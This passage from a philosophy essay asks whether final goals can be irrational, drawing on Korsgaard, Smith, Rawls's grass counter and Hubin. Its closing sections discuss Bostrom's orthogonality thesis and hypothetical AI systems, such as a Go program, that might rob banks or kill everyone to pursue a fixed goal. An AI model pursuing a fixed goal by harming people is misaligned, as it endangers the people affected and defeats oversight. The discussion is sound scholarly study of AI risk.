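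Many readers have doubted step 4, because something can be necessary for what we value without being valuable itself. Rescuing people from fires requires fires, but we can admire firefighters without valuing fires. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) no longer relies on a general principle that whatever makes value possible must be valuable. She says that to value a person is to treat that person's interests and choices as worth serving. On this account, if Caligula pursues what he cares about only because he cares about it, he already values himself.

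The tyrant might deny the description and say that the screaming matters, not his enjoyment of it. But even if he accepts the description, he still has to go from valuing his own humanity to valuing everyone else's, and Korsgaard has agreed that consistency doesn't require that step.

In *The Sources of Normativity* Korsgaard relies instead on the claim that reasons are public. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that nobody could have a language that no one else could possibly understand. If I alone decided what counted as using a word correctly, I could never use it wrongly, so it would have no meaning. Korsgaard thinks that reasons can't be essentially private either. She imagines asking a stranger who is tormenting her how he would like it if someone did that to him. He realises that he would resent it and think that his tormentor was obliged to stop. He would make this demand simply as a person,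 so he must accept the same demand from other people.

The tormentor could say that his own case is different because he is himself. Korsgaard believes that nobody can really maintain this, because the tormentor would have to hear the other person's words as mere noise, which is almost impossible when he knows the language.

Caligula enjoys his victim's words because he understands them, and a victim who could only make noises might disappoint him. He also doesn't have to resent someone who torments him, just as a chess player doesn't have to resent an opponent who sees the trap.

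The comparison with language also proves less than Korsgaard needs. She acknowledges that Wittgenstein's argument allows a personal language, provided that others could learn it. By analogy, it would rule out only reasons that nobody else could understand. Caligula's reasons are easy to understand, and a courtier with the same tastes could adopt them. To go further, Korsgaard needs the premise that understanding another person's reason already gives you that reason to some extent. This is a claim about how people respond to each other, and she points out that we give directions and open doors without asking why we should. But a man who understands a plea and gives it no weight hasn't contradicted himself.

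Even if the plea did give the tormentor a reason to stop, that reason might not be enough. Korsgaard compares him to someone who hears their name called in the street and has a reason to stop, but may have a better one to hurry on. In a footnote, she adds that the laws arising from our humanity need not always override those of our other identities.

### Cohen's mafioso

In comments published with Korsgaard's lectures, the philosopher G. A. Cohen describes an idealised mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires him to do something hideous that he would rather not do, he steels himself and does it, because he could not live with himself otherwise. On Korsgaard's account, a person has an obligation not to do what would make him cease to be who he is in his own eyes. By that account, the mafioso has an obligation to do the hideous thing, just as a doctor has one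 to keep her patients' secrets.

Korsgaard replies that in one sense he really is obligated. But if he kept reflecting, he would see that his role matters to him only because his humanity does, and that the role is inconsistent with the value of humanity. He would then have to give up the role.

If the mafioso has to value everyone's humanity, he can't go on killing people for the sake of the code. But if he has to value only his own, he can reflect for as long as he likes and remain a mafioso.

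### Enoch on not caring to be an agent

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent. His objection would apply even if Korsgaard had shown that every agent must value everyone's humanity. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the commitments that agency supposedly involves. Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, explains the objection with chess, whose rules and aim give you no reason to checkmate anyone if you don't care about playing. Similarly, if only people who value humanity count as acting, Caligula could say that he doesn't care whether he counts as acting and will go on making plans and carrying them out.

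Defenders of arguments like Korsgaard's reply that no one can opt out of agency, because asking whether to be an agent, or deciding to stop being one, is already an exercise of agency. Leffler thinks this reply applies only to people who are agents to begin with. Another creature might always have been a shmagent, with a psychology that never included Kant's categorical imperative, and the nature of agency would not bind it.

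Being unable to leave may also not matter so much. A man stuck in a mountain hut with someone who insists on playing chess may be unable to avoid the game, but that doesn't give him a reason to care about winning.

Others think Enoch asks for too much. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, argues that both sides have mistaken where agency's norms get their authority, and so have overestimated the objection. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. This seems plausible, since a citizen may have to obey her country's laws even though she had no reason to be born there.

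In Caligula's case, it is more useful to ask what "agent" means. He is an agent in the ordinary sense, because he deliberates, chooses and acts on his choices. If agency in that sense included a commitment to other people's humanity, he couldn't escape the commitment by saying that he didn't care about agency, but nobody has shown that it does. If agency instead includes the commitment by definition, then no agent can be consistently cruel, but a creature that behaves exactly like Caligula still can be.

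### Smith's hope that coherent desires would converge

Smith's *The Moral Problem* looks to what Caligula would want after ideal reflection for a commitment that conflicts with his cruelty. It holds that what we have reason to do depends on what we would want if we were fully rational, and that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. If this is right, Caligula and a kind person can't both be fully rational, even if each has consistent desires now.

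The convergence is supposed to come from making desires more systematic. Suppose Rosa wants to help an injured neighbour, free a dog from a trap and spare her brother a painful operation. A general desire that suffering should stop would explain and justify all three, so she adds it. Her indifference to people suffering in distant countries now fits poorly with her other desires, and she gives it up. Smith hopes that if fully informed people reflected enough in this way, they would all reach the same general desires. He finds some encouragement in history, because people once disagreed deeply about slavery and argument helped produce wide agreement.

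Caligula's desires need very little systematising, because one general desire, that others should suffer, explains everything else he wants. By this measure his desires are more unified than Rosa's, since she presumably also cares about music and her friends.

A critic might object that the tyrant makes an exception for himself. He could remove the exception by wanting nobody to suffer, but he would have to change much less if he instead wanted everyone to suffer, himself included. Unifying one's desires doesn't favour kindness unless one starts with desires like Rosa's.

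Many defenders of slavery had false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and most had some sympathy for somebody, so abolitionists could appeal to the facts and to feelings their opponents already had. An argument that works by extending a person's sympathy can't work on someone who has none, so the history of slavery doesn't show what would happen to someone who started with Caligula's goals.

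Removing the conflicts within each person's desires, then, won't make different people's desires converge. A saint and a sadist may each have perfectly coherent desires, with nothing in either set that would lead one to adopt the other's. Smith needs a richer notion of coherence, on which a general desire must also *justify* the particular ones beneath it. One could then say that Caligula's desire for suffering explains his wish to hurt a particular man but doesn't justify it. Most people surely think this. But defending it requires saying why relieving pain is a better justification than causing it, and the answer will presumably be that pain is bad.

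The argument about future agony rests on the idea that coherent agents want to protect their own ability to reason and act. In several papers from the 2010s, Smith tries to extend this concern to other people's abilities. Torture interferes with a victim's ability to think and to do what he wants, but it need not interfere with Caligula's. Caligula needs a sound mind to plan well, but he can protect his own without protecting his victims'. For the argument to apply to Caligula, Smith has to show that an agent who protects his own later use of these abilities must, to be coherent, protect other people's as well.

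## Counting blades of grass and what substantive criteria add

Caligula's goal does so much harm that it is hard to tell whether people who call it irrational have found a failure of reasoning or are simply horrified. A harmless goal makes a better test. The political philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man, here called Simon, is otherwise intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee.

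Simon passes the formal tests. He can count grass while still wanting to, and counting doesn't interfere with that desire. He always prefers more counting to less, so his preferences aren't circular. He can put a ceiling on the value of extra blades, which avoids Helen's trouble with gambles. He expects to feel the same way next year, and the same on Tuesdays as on other days.

The grass counter comes closest to trouble with the concepts in his goal. Suppose a lawn of 100 square metres has 50,000 blades per square metre, and he counts one blade a second for eight hours a day. He will need about 174 days, and by then some blades will have died and others will have come up, so it is unclear which blades his total represents. But he can choose smaller plots, or say that he wants to count and doesn't mind about the total.

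### Piper's objection to the Humean model

Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, thinks that Simon's goal is plainly irrational and that a popular model of rationality can't explain why. On this model, reason finds the most efficient means to our final goals but can't assess whether those goals are rational. Piper adds the examples of someone who spends their evenings howling at the moon and of the billionaire Howard Hughes, who spent his last years drugged in a dark, dirty room, watching old films and accumulating land and money. By the model's standard, all these people are rational if they pursue their goals efficiently. So either rationality matters less to our idea of ourselves as agents than many philosophers have thought, or the model is wrong about final goals.

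Some scholars have tried to defend Hume against this objection by finding an account of rational ends elsewhere in his work, such as his discussion of the calm passions. Piper argues that the texts don't support these readings, and that Hume meant what he said about preferring one's own total ruin.

Hughes is a weaker example than Simon because his way of living may have frustrated other desires he had, and a defender of the coherence-only standard could criticise him for that ordinary conflict. Simon has no such conflict if he enjoys nothing else, but that stipulation is hard to keep in mind. Rawls says that if we met such a man, we would try other explanations, such as that he had acquired an aversion to company early in life and counted grass to avoid people. Counting would then be a means, and perhaps a bad one. We may feel that Simon is irrational partly because we doubt that he is as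 Rawls describes him.

If some of the feeling remains, a critic needs a substantive criterion to justify it. Philosophers have developed several of the candidate criteria as accounts of well-being, which say what makes a person's life go well for that person. Well-being is different from rationality, since someone can rationally give up her own good to save a stranger, but a critic can adapt the same ideas to test goals.

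### Reasons that don't depend on desires

Parfit criticizes Martin by asking whether Martin's goal is in any respect worth wanting. The same test counts against Caligula's goal if other people's suffering gives everyone a reason not to cause it.

Simon's goal may meet a substantive criterion, since counting gives him pleasure and pleasure seems worth wanting. A clearer failure would be an imagined brother, Tom, who gets no pleasure from counting grass but wants to do it for its own sake and gives up his friends and sleep for it. Parfit could say that Tom has no reason to count and good reasons to stop. Ben might be in the same position, since we aren't told that he enjoys turning pebbles.

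The criterion assumes that some reasons hold whatever a person wants, which Street and other subjectivists deny. It also needs an account of which reasons a person can be blamed for missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lois, who doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat it, but she isn't irrational if she does. Defenders of substantive rationality can reply that it only requires people to respond to reasons their evidence makes available. But Tom knows every ordinary fact about grass. If counting blades of it is worthless, his critics have to explain how this is available to him when nothing he observes reveals it.

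### Saying what is good about a saucer of mud

The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe discussed a desire for a saucer of mud and thought that someone who wants a thing should be able to give a "desirability characterization" of it. Bruckner explains in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* (2016) that this is a description that lets other people understand what the person sees as good in the thing. He argues that getting what you want makes you better off if and only if you could give such a description when asked. A woman who wants to watch the sunset meets this condition if she can say that the colours are gorgeous, but not if she can say only that it is a habit from childhood and has no idea what appeals to her about it.

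As a test of goals, this would exclude Tom if he can only repeat that he wants to count, and Martin if all he can say in favor of the agony is that it will be on a Tuesday. Simon can say that he finds counting peaceful, or that he likes being the only person who knows the number, and Bruckner thinks people with desires like Simon's can pass. Unfortunately, Caligula can pass too, because he can say that he enjoys having power over people, and most people understand the appeal of power even if what he does with it disgusts them.

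The result also depends on who is listening. "The colours are gorgeous" explains the woman's desire to people who enjoy colours. On an island where everybody counted grass, nobody would ask Simon to explain himself, but they might ask her. If the audience is whoever happens to be nearby, a person could make a goal rational by moving to a different community. We could instead define the audience as anyone who can recognise what is good, but then we need an account of what is good to apply the test. It is also unclear why being able to explain oneself matters so much, since Simon's goal would seem no worse if he loved counting but was bad with words.

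### Desires that survive full information

Richard Brandt proposed that the desires that count towards a person's good are those that would survive exposure to the relevant information, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton, whom Bruckner quotes, similarly proposed that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances and made no mistakes in reasoning.

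A test like this excludes many goals that consistency allows. A boy who dreams of going to sea may lose interest once he knows what the work is like. Whether Simon would lose interest in counting grass if he understood what else he could do with his abilities depends on his psychology. Perhaps he has tried teaching, chess and the piano, and still prefers lawns. More facts might not change Martin's or Caligula's goals either, since both already know exactly how much the pain will hurt.

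This test isn't strictly a substantive criterion, because it faults a desire for how it would change with more information, not for its object. It therefore appeals to people who don't believe in objective reasons, but it assumes that if learning more would remove a desire, the desire was flawed. A student who watches enough films of operations may stop wanting to be a surgeon, and that hardly shows that surgery was a mistaken ambition. A defender of the test could say that she paid too much attention to the blood and too little to the patients who recovered. To say how much attention each fact deserves, though, the defender may have to rely on a view about what is worth caring about.

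### Human flourishing and Rawls's verdict

Bruckner quotes Richard Kraut, who describes a person whose project is to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt. Kraut says we "fail to see why it is worth his while". This could be because people live well by exercising their natural powers, a view that goes back to Aristotle, and the project uses very little of what a human being can do.

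Simon's goal looks bad by the standard of flourishing, even though he enjoys it. So do Dora's wish to be stupid and, if treating people justly is part of living well, Caligula's goal. But this criterion assumes that human nature sets the standard for everyone, including people it doesn't suit. Suppose someone tells Simon that his good consists of friendship and philosophy, which don't interest him. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* mentions the worry that purely objective accounts of well-being are alienating in this way. Hybrid theories avoid the problem by counting something as good for a person only if it is objectively valuable and the person has a favourable attitude to it. If counting grass has no objective value and Simon cares about nothing else, a hybrid theorist would have to say that nothing in his life is good for him.

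Rawls comes close to a test of flourishing with his Aristotelian Principle. Other things being equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers, for example, generally prefers chess. So most people have good reason to plan to develop their abilities. But Rawls offers the principle as a psychological tendency, not a rule everyone must obey.

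His definition of a person's good doesn't depend on it. A person's good is determined by a rational plan of life, which must meet two conditions:

1. The plan is consistent with the principles of rational choice, applied to all the relevant features of the person's situation.
2. Among the plans that meet the first condition, it is the one the person would choose with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences.

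Rawls accepts that if Simon by nature enjoys only counting grass, and this can't feasibly be changed, then a rational plan for him will centre on counting, and counting is good for him. The condition about changing him matters because he might, after thinking it over, choose a treatment that would let him enjoy music and friendship as well.

Simon could even follow the Aristotelian Principle. Rawls suggests that a prisoner in a cell might invent elaborate versions of daily routines that other people do without thinking. Similarly, Simon could learn to count by species, or to estimate the number of blades in a whole meadow from a few samples, and keep improving for decades.

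| Test | Simon, who enjoys counting | Martin's Tuesdays | Caligula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Objective reasons | Passes if pleasure is a reason | Fails | Fails if others' suffering is a reason for him |
| Intelligibility | Passes if he can say what he likes about it | Fails if he can cite only the day | Passes |
| Full information | Passes if he would still want it | Passes if he would still want it | Passes if he would still want it |
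| Flourishing | Fails | Fails if avoiding needless agony is part of living well | Fails if justice is part of living well |

Only flourishing clearly counts against Simon, so anyone who shares Piper's confidence that he is irrational needs a fairly demanding view of how people should live.

### Hubin on ends without foundations

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that Humeans need none of these criteria. Critics such as Korsgaard and Warren Quinn have suspected that, without reasons for our final ends, there can't be reasons for the means either. The problem comes from three claims:

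1. Practical reason endorses things only because they serve an agent's ends.
2. Ends can't give us reasons to take the means unless there are reasons for the ends.
3. Nobody can assess final ends as rational or irrational in themselves.

Together these claims imply that practical reason endorses nothing. Hubin rejects the second claim, using an analogy from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A parking regulation is legally valid if the council had the power to make it under a valid statute. The statute is valid if it meets the society's basic rule for recognising laws. But the basic rule is neither valid nor invalid, because people just accept it. Hart compared asking whether it is valid to asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is the correct length.

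Final ends play the same part in Hubin's theory. Visiting a lawn is rationally advisable for Simon because it serves what he values. His valuing of counting is a brute fact about him and is neither advisable nor inadvisable in itself.

A Humean can still criticise much of what people do. Hubin describes Amelia, who most wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother and tries to get it by avoiding conflict. Only standing up to her mother would work, so she should do that instead. If a good relationship is impossible, and wanting it takes time she needs for her other goals, she has a reason to get rid of the desire, though the desire isn't irrational in itself. This kind of criticism has little force against Simon, because he has few other goals for counting to interfere with.

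The Humean can also distinguish valuing something from merely tending to do it. Quinn imagined a person with a bare disposition to turn on any radio that is off, and couldn't see how this gave the person a reason to turn radios on. Hubin agrees, but points out that people are also disposed to fall asleep in meetings without valuing it. Simon might have no reason to continue if he simply found himself counting, as some people count stairs, but he loves counting.

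Hubin would say that a critic like Piper, in demanding a test of final ends, rejects the Humean theory without arguing against it. That is a fair reply to a bare demand. But Piper also gives examples in which something seems to have gone wrong, and a Humean should explain why it seems so. Hubin could say that we are judging Simon by our own values. He accepts that we may do this, and says he would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons their own values give them. People can therefore tell Simon that he is wasting his life, as long as they don't call it a failure of practical rationality.

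Much of the disagreement then seems to be about how to use the word "rational". It remains open whether Simon really is wasting his life or his critics merely have different values. Hubin shows that a Humean can explain reasons for means without answering that question.

### Calling a goal unintelligent

Most people would probably call Simon's goal stupid before they called it irrational. If they mean that he is bad at working things out, they are wrong, because he does this well for his clients. They may instead mean that an intelligent person would see that counting grass isn't worth doing, which assumes that there is a fact about what is worth doing. Opponents say that this use of "stupid" adds objective morality to a word for mental ability.

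The charge is only partly fair. Simon wrongs nobody, so his critics may be claiming that counting grass isn't worthwhile, which need not be a moral claim. It need not be an objective one either, since someone who accepts Brandt's test may mean only that Simon would lose interest if he knew more. A critic who argues openly that some goals are worthless isn't hiding an assumption. The charge does apply to someone who infers from an agent's high intelligence that it won't want to count grass, but never explains how the two are connected.

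Bostrom avoids the difficulty by defining intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. By this definition, an artificial intelligence could be brilliant and have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal. Bostrom takes no stand on whether Parfit is right to call indifference to Tuesdays irrational, because he only needs it not to be necessarily unintelligent. Similarly, he argues that even if every fully rational agent would understand the moral facts and act on them, a highly intelligent agent might lack some other ability that this requires.

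So the orthogonality thesis is compatible with every criterion in the table, and it can't show that Simon is rational. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis similarly, as the claim that skill in means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee concern for human welfare or the moral good. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by moving from this theoretical possibility to stronger claims. That objection is reasonable where it applies, since we can't infer from the possibility of a sand-counting AI how likely anyone is to build one.

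### Müller and Cannon on reflecting about goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's sense but doubt that it holds for general intelligence of the human kind. In their comparison, a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think that a person brought up to count grains of sand could step back as the general does and revise the goal, and they ask what would stop a more intelligent machine from doing the same.

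Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose that such a program might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the program could have these thoughts but not the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go.

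Häggström replies that the program could consider such a thought, but that intelligence also involves rejecting what is false. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program uses "negative utility" to mean fewer wins at Go, it will reject the claim that killing everyone has negative utility even when the number of wins stays the same, because under that definition the claim is false. Like the paperclip maker, it would judge any new goal by its current one.

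The example of the general supports this reply, since she gives up a battle to win the war without asking whether the war is worth winning. People do sometimes revise deeper goals, but a man who gives up counting sand usually does so because he also cares about company, money or being useful. Simon cares about none of these for its own sake, so he might reflect for a long time and still go back to counting blades of grass.

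For intelligence alone to change his mind, Häggström thinks three disputed claims would have to be true together:

- *Moral realism*: there are objective moral truths.
- *Moral cognitivism*, in the form needed here: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
- *Moral internalism*: any such agent who knows them will act on them.

(In Simon's case, the truths would have to cover what is worth doing as well as what is right.) Häggström is sceptical but doesn't rule the combination out. He also admits that his own defence of orthogonality is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent AI can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which would be false if all three claims were true.

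Some critics of the thesis find the combination plausible. They argue that a mind far better than ours at reasoning would discover what is worth pursuing, just as it would learn calculus. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that it would be odd for an AI to master moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never use it to question its goal of making paperclips. He grants that this is possible but denies that it is obvious.

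The comparison with calculus is weaker than it seems, because someone who accepts the axioms and denies a theorem contradicts himself, while Simon's view that counting grass is worthwhile leads to no contradiction. Careful reasoning can therefore reveal the mathematical mistake, but it need not bring Simon's values, or Caligula's, any closer to other people's. A realist can answer that good reasoners also grasp new truths directly, as people seem to when they realise that a pain is no less bad for falling on a Tuesday. But that answer relies on a kind of insight that Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't include.

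*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is correct, AI systems could discover objective values and adopt them voluntarily, simply because they are rational agents. It also stresses that agents can break moral laws but not physical ones. An agent that recognised a moral law might therefore still break it, so the argument needs internalism to connect recognising a moral law with following it.

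*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values, arguing that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect intelligent animals to care about food and safety. But Simon can care about them too, as means to more counting, and the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, including ones that didn't evolve.

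### Whether incoherence matters by itself

Niko Kolodny, Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord have argued, in related ways, that incoherence matters because it is a sign that someone has failed to respond to reasons. Defenders of the coherence-only standard, by contrast, treat consistency as the secure test and views about worth as a disputed addition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kiesewetter's version of this idea. A combination of attitudes is structurally irrational if, whatever the person's situation, at least one of the attitudes lacks enough support from reasons. For example, nobody's evidence can sufficiently support both the belief that a museum opens on Mondays and the belief that it doesn't. So if someone holds both beliefs, we can tell that at least one is unsupported, even if we don't know which.

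The account doesn't require villains to have reasons for villainy. If the madman intends to start a nuclear war but doesn't intend to press the button, his intention to start the war may be the attitude that lacks support.

A Humean who criticises goals only when they clash has a problem if a clash is a fault only because reasons can't support both sides. Criticising a clash between final goals would then presuppose reasons for and against final goals, and the Humean denies that there are any. He could reply that all reasons come from desires, but when two final desires clash, he has no further reasons for judging that either lacks support.

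Broome and Jonathan Way have objected that each part of an incoherent combination may be permissible. Suppose you have good enough reason to go to the supermarket and good enough reason to stay at home. You intend to go, and you believe on good evidence that you must get on your bike to do so, but you don't intend to get on your bike. Your reasons seem to permit each of these attitudes, yet together they are incoherent. A similar problem arises for credences. If your evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in rain, it also permits either 0.4 or 0.39 in no rain. Credences of 0.61 in rain and 0.4 in no rain are then each permitted when considered separately, but they add up to 1.01 instead of 1.

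Kolodny and Lord reply that forming an intention can change your reasons, so that once you intend to go to the supermarket, you have to intend to get on your bike. Kiesewetter replies that keeping an intention you won't carry out can lead you to waste resources. For instance, Simon might turn down paid work because he intends to visit a distant lawn, and then never buy the train ticket. This explains why such intentions are usually bad to have. But if Simon's intention could not lead him to waste anything, he would still seem incoherent, and it is harder to see which reason he would have ignored.

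Worsnip, who wrote the encyclopedia entry with Kiesewetter, thinks that structural and substantive rationality are genuine and that neither reduces to the other, so he has to explain how they fit together. Wide-scope requirements help because they don't specify which attitude should change, which depends instead on the person's reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. Given his evidence, he should give up the first belief rather than conclude that he can fly.

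A Humean can accept Worsnip's view of coherence without accepting substantive rationality, but he still has to say why incoherence is a fault. He could give Fullhart and Martinez's answer, that incoherent attitudes can't all fit the world. That answer doesn't require reasons for final goals, but it may not persuade someone who doesn't care whether his attitudes fit the world.

Other philosophers, including Wedgwood, think that responding properly to the reasons one's evidence provides is a kind of coherence. But Worsnip and Daniel Fogal argue that a person can miss a reason without any conflict among her attitudes. The encyclopedia's example is a woman who believes that the Orioles will win today's baseball game because she overestimates the strength of her evidence. Similarly, if counting grass without pleasure is worthless, Tom has missed a good reason to stop, but there may be no conflict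 among his attitudes.
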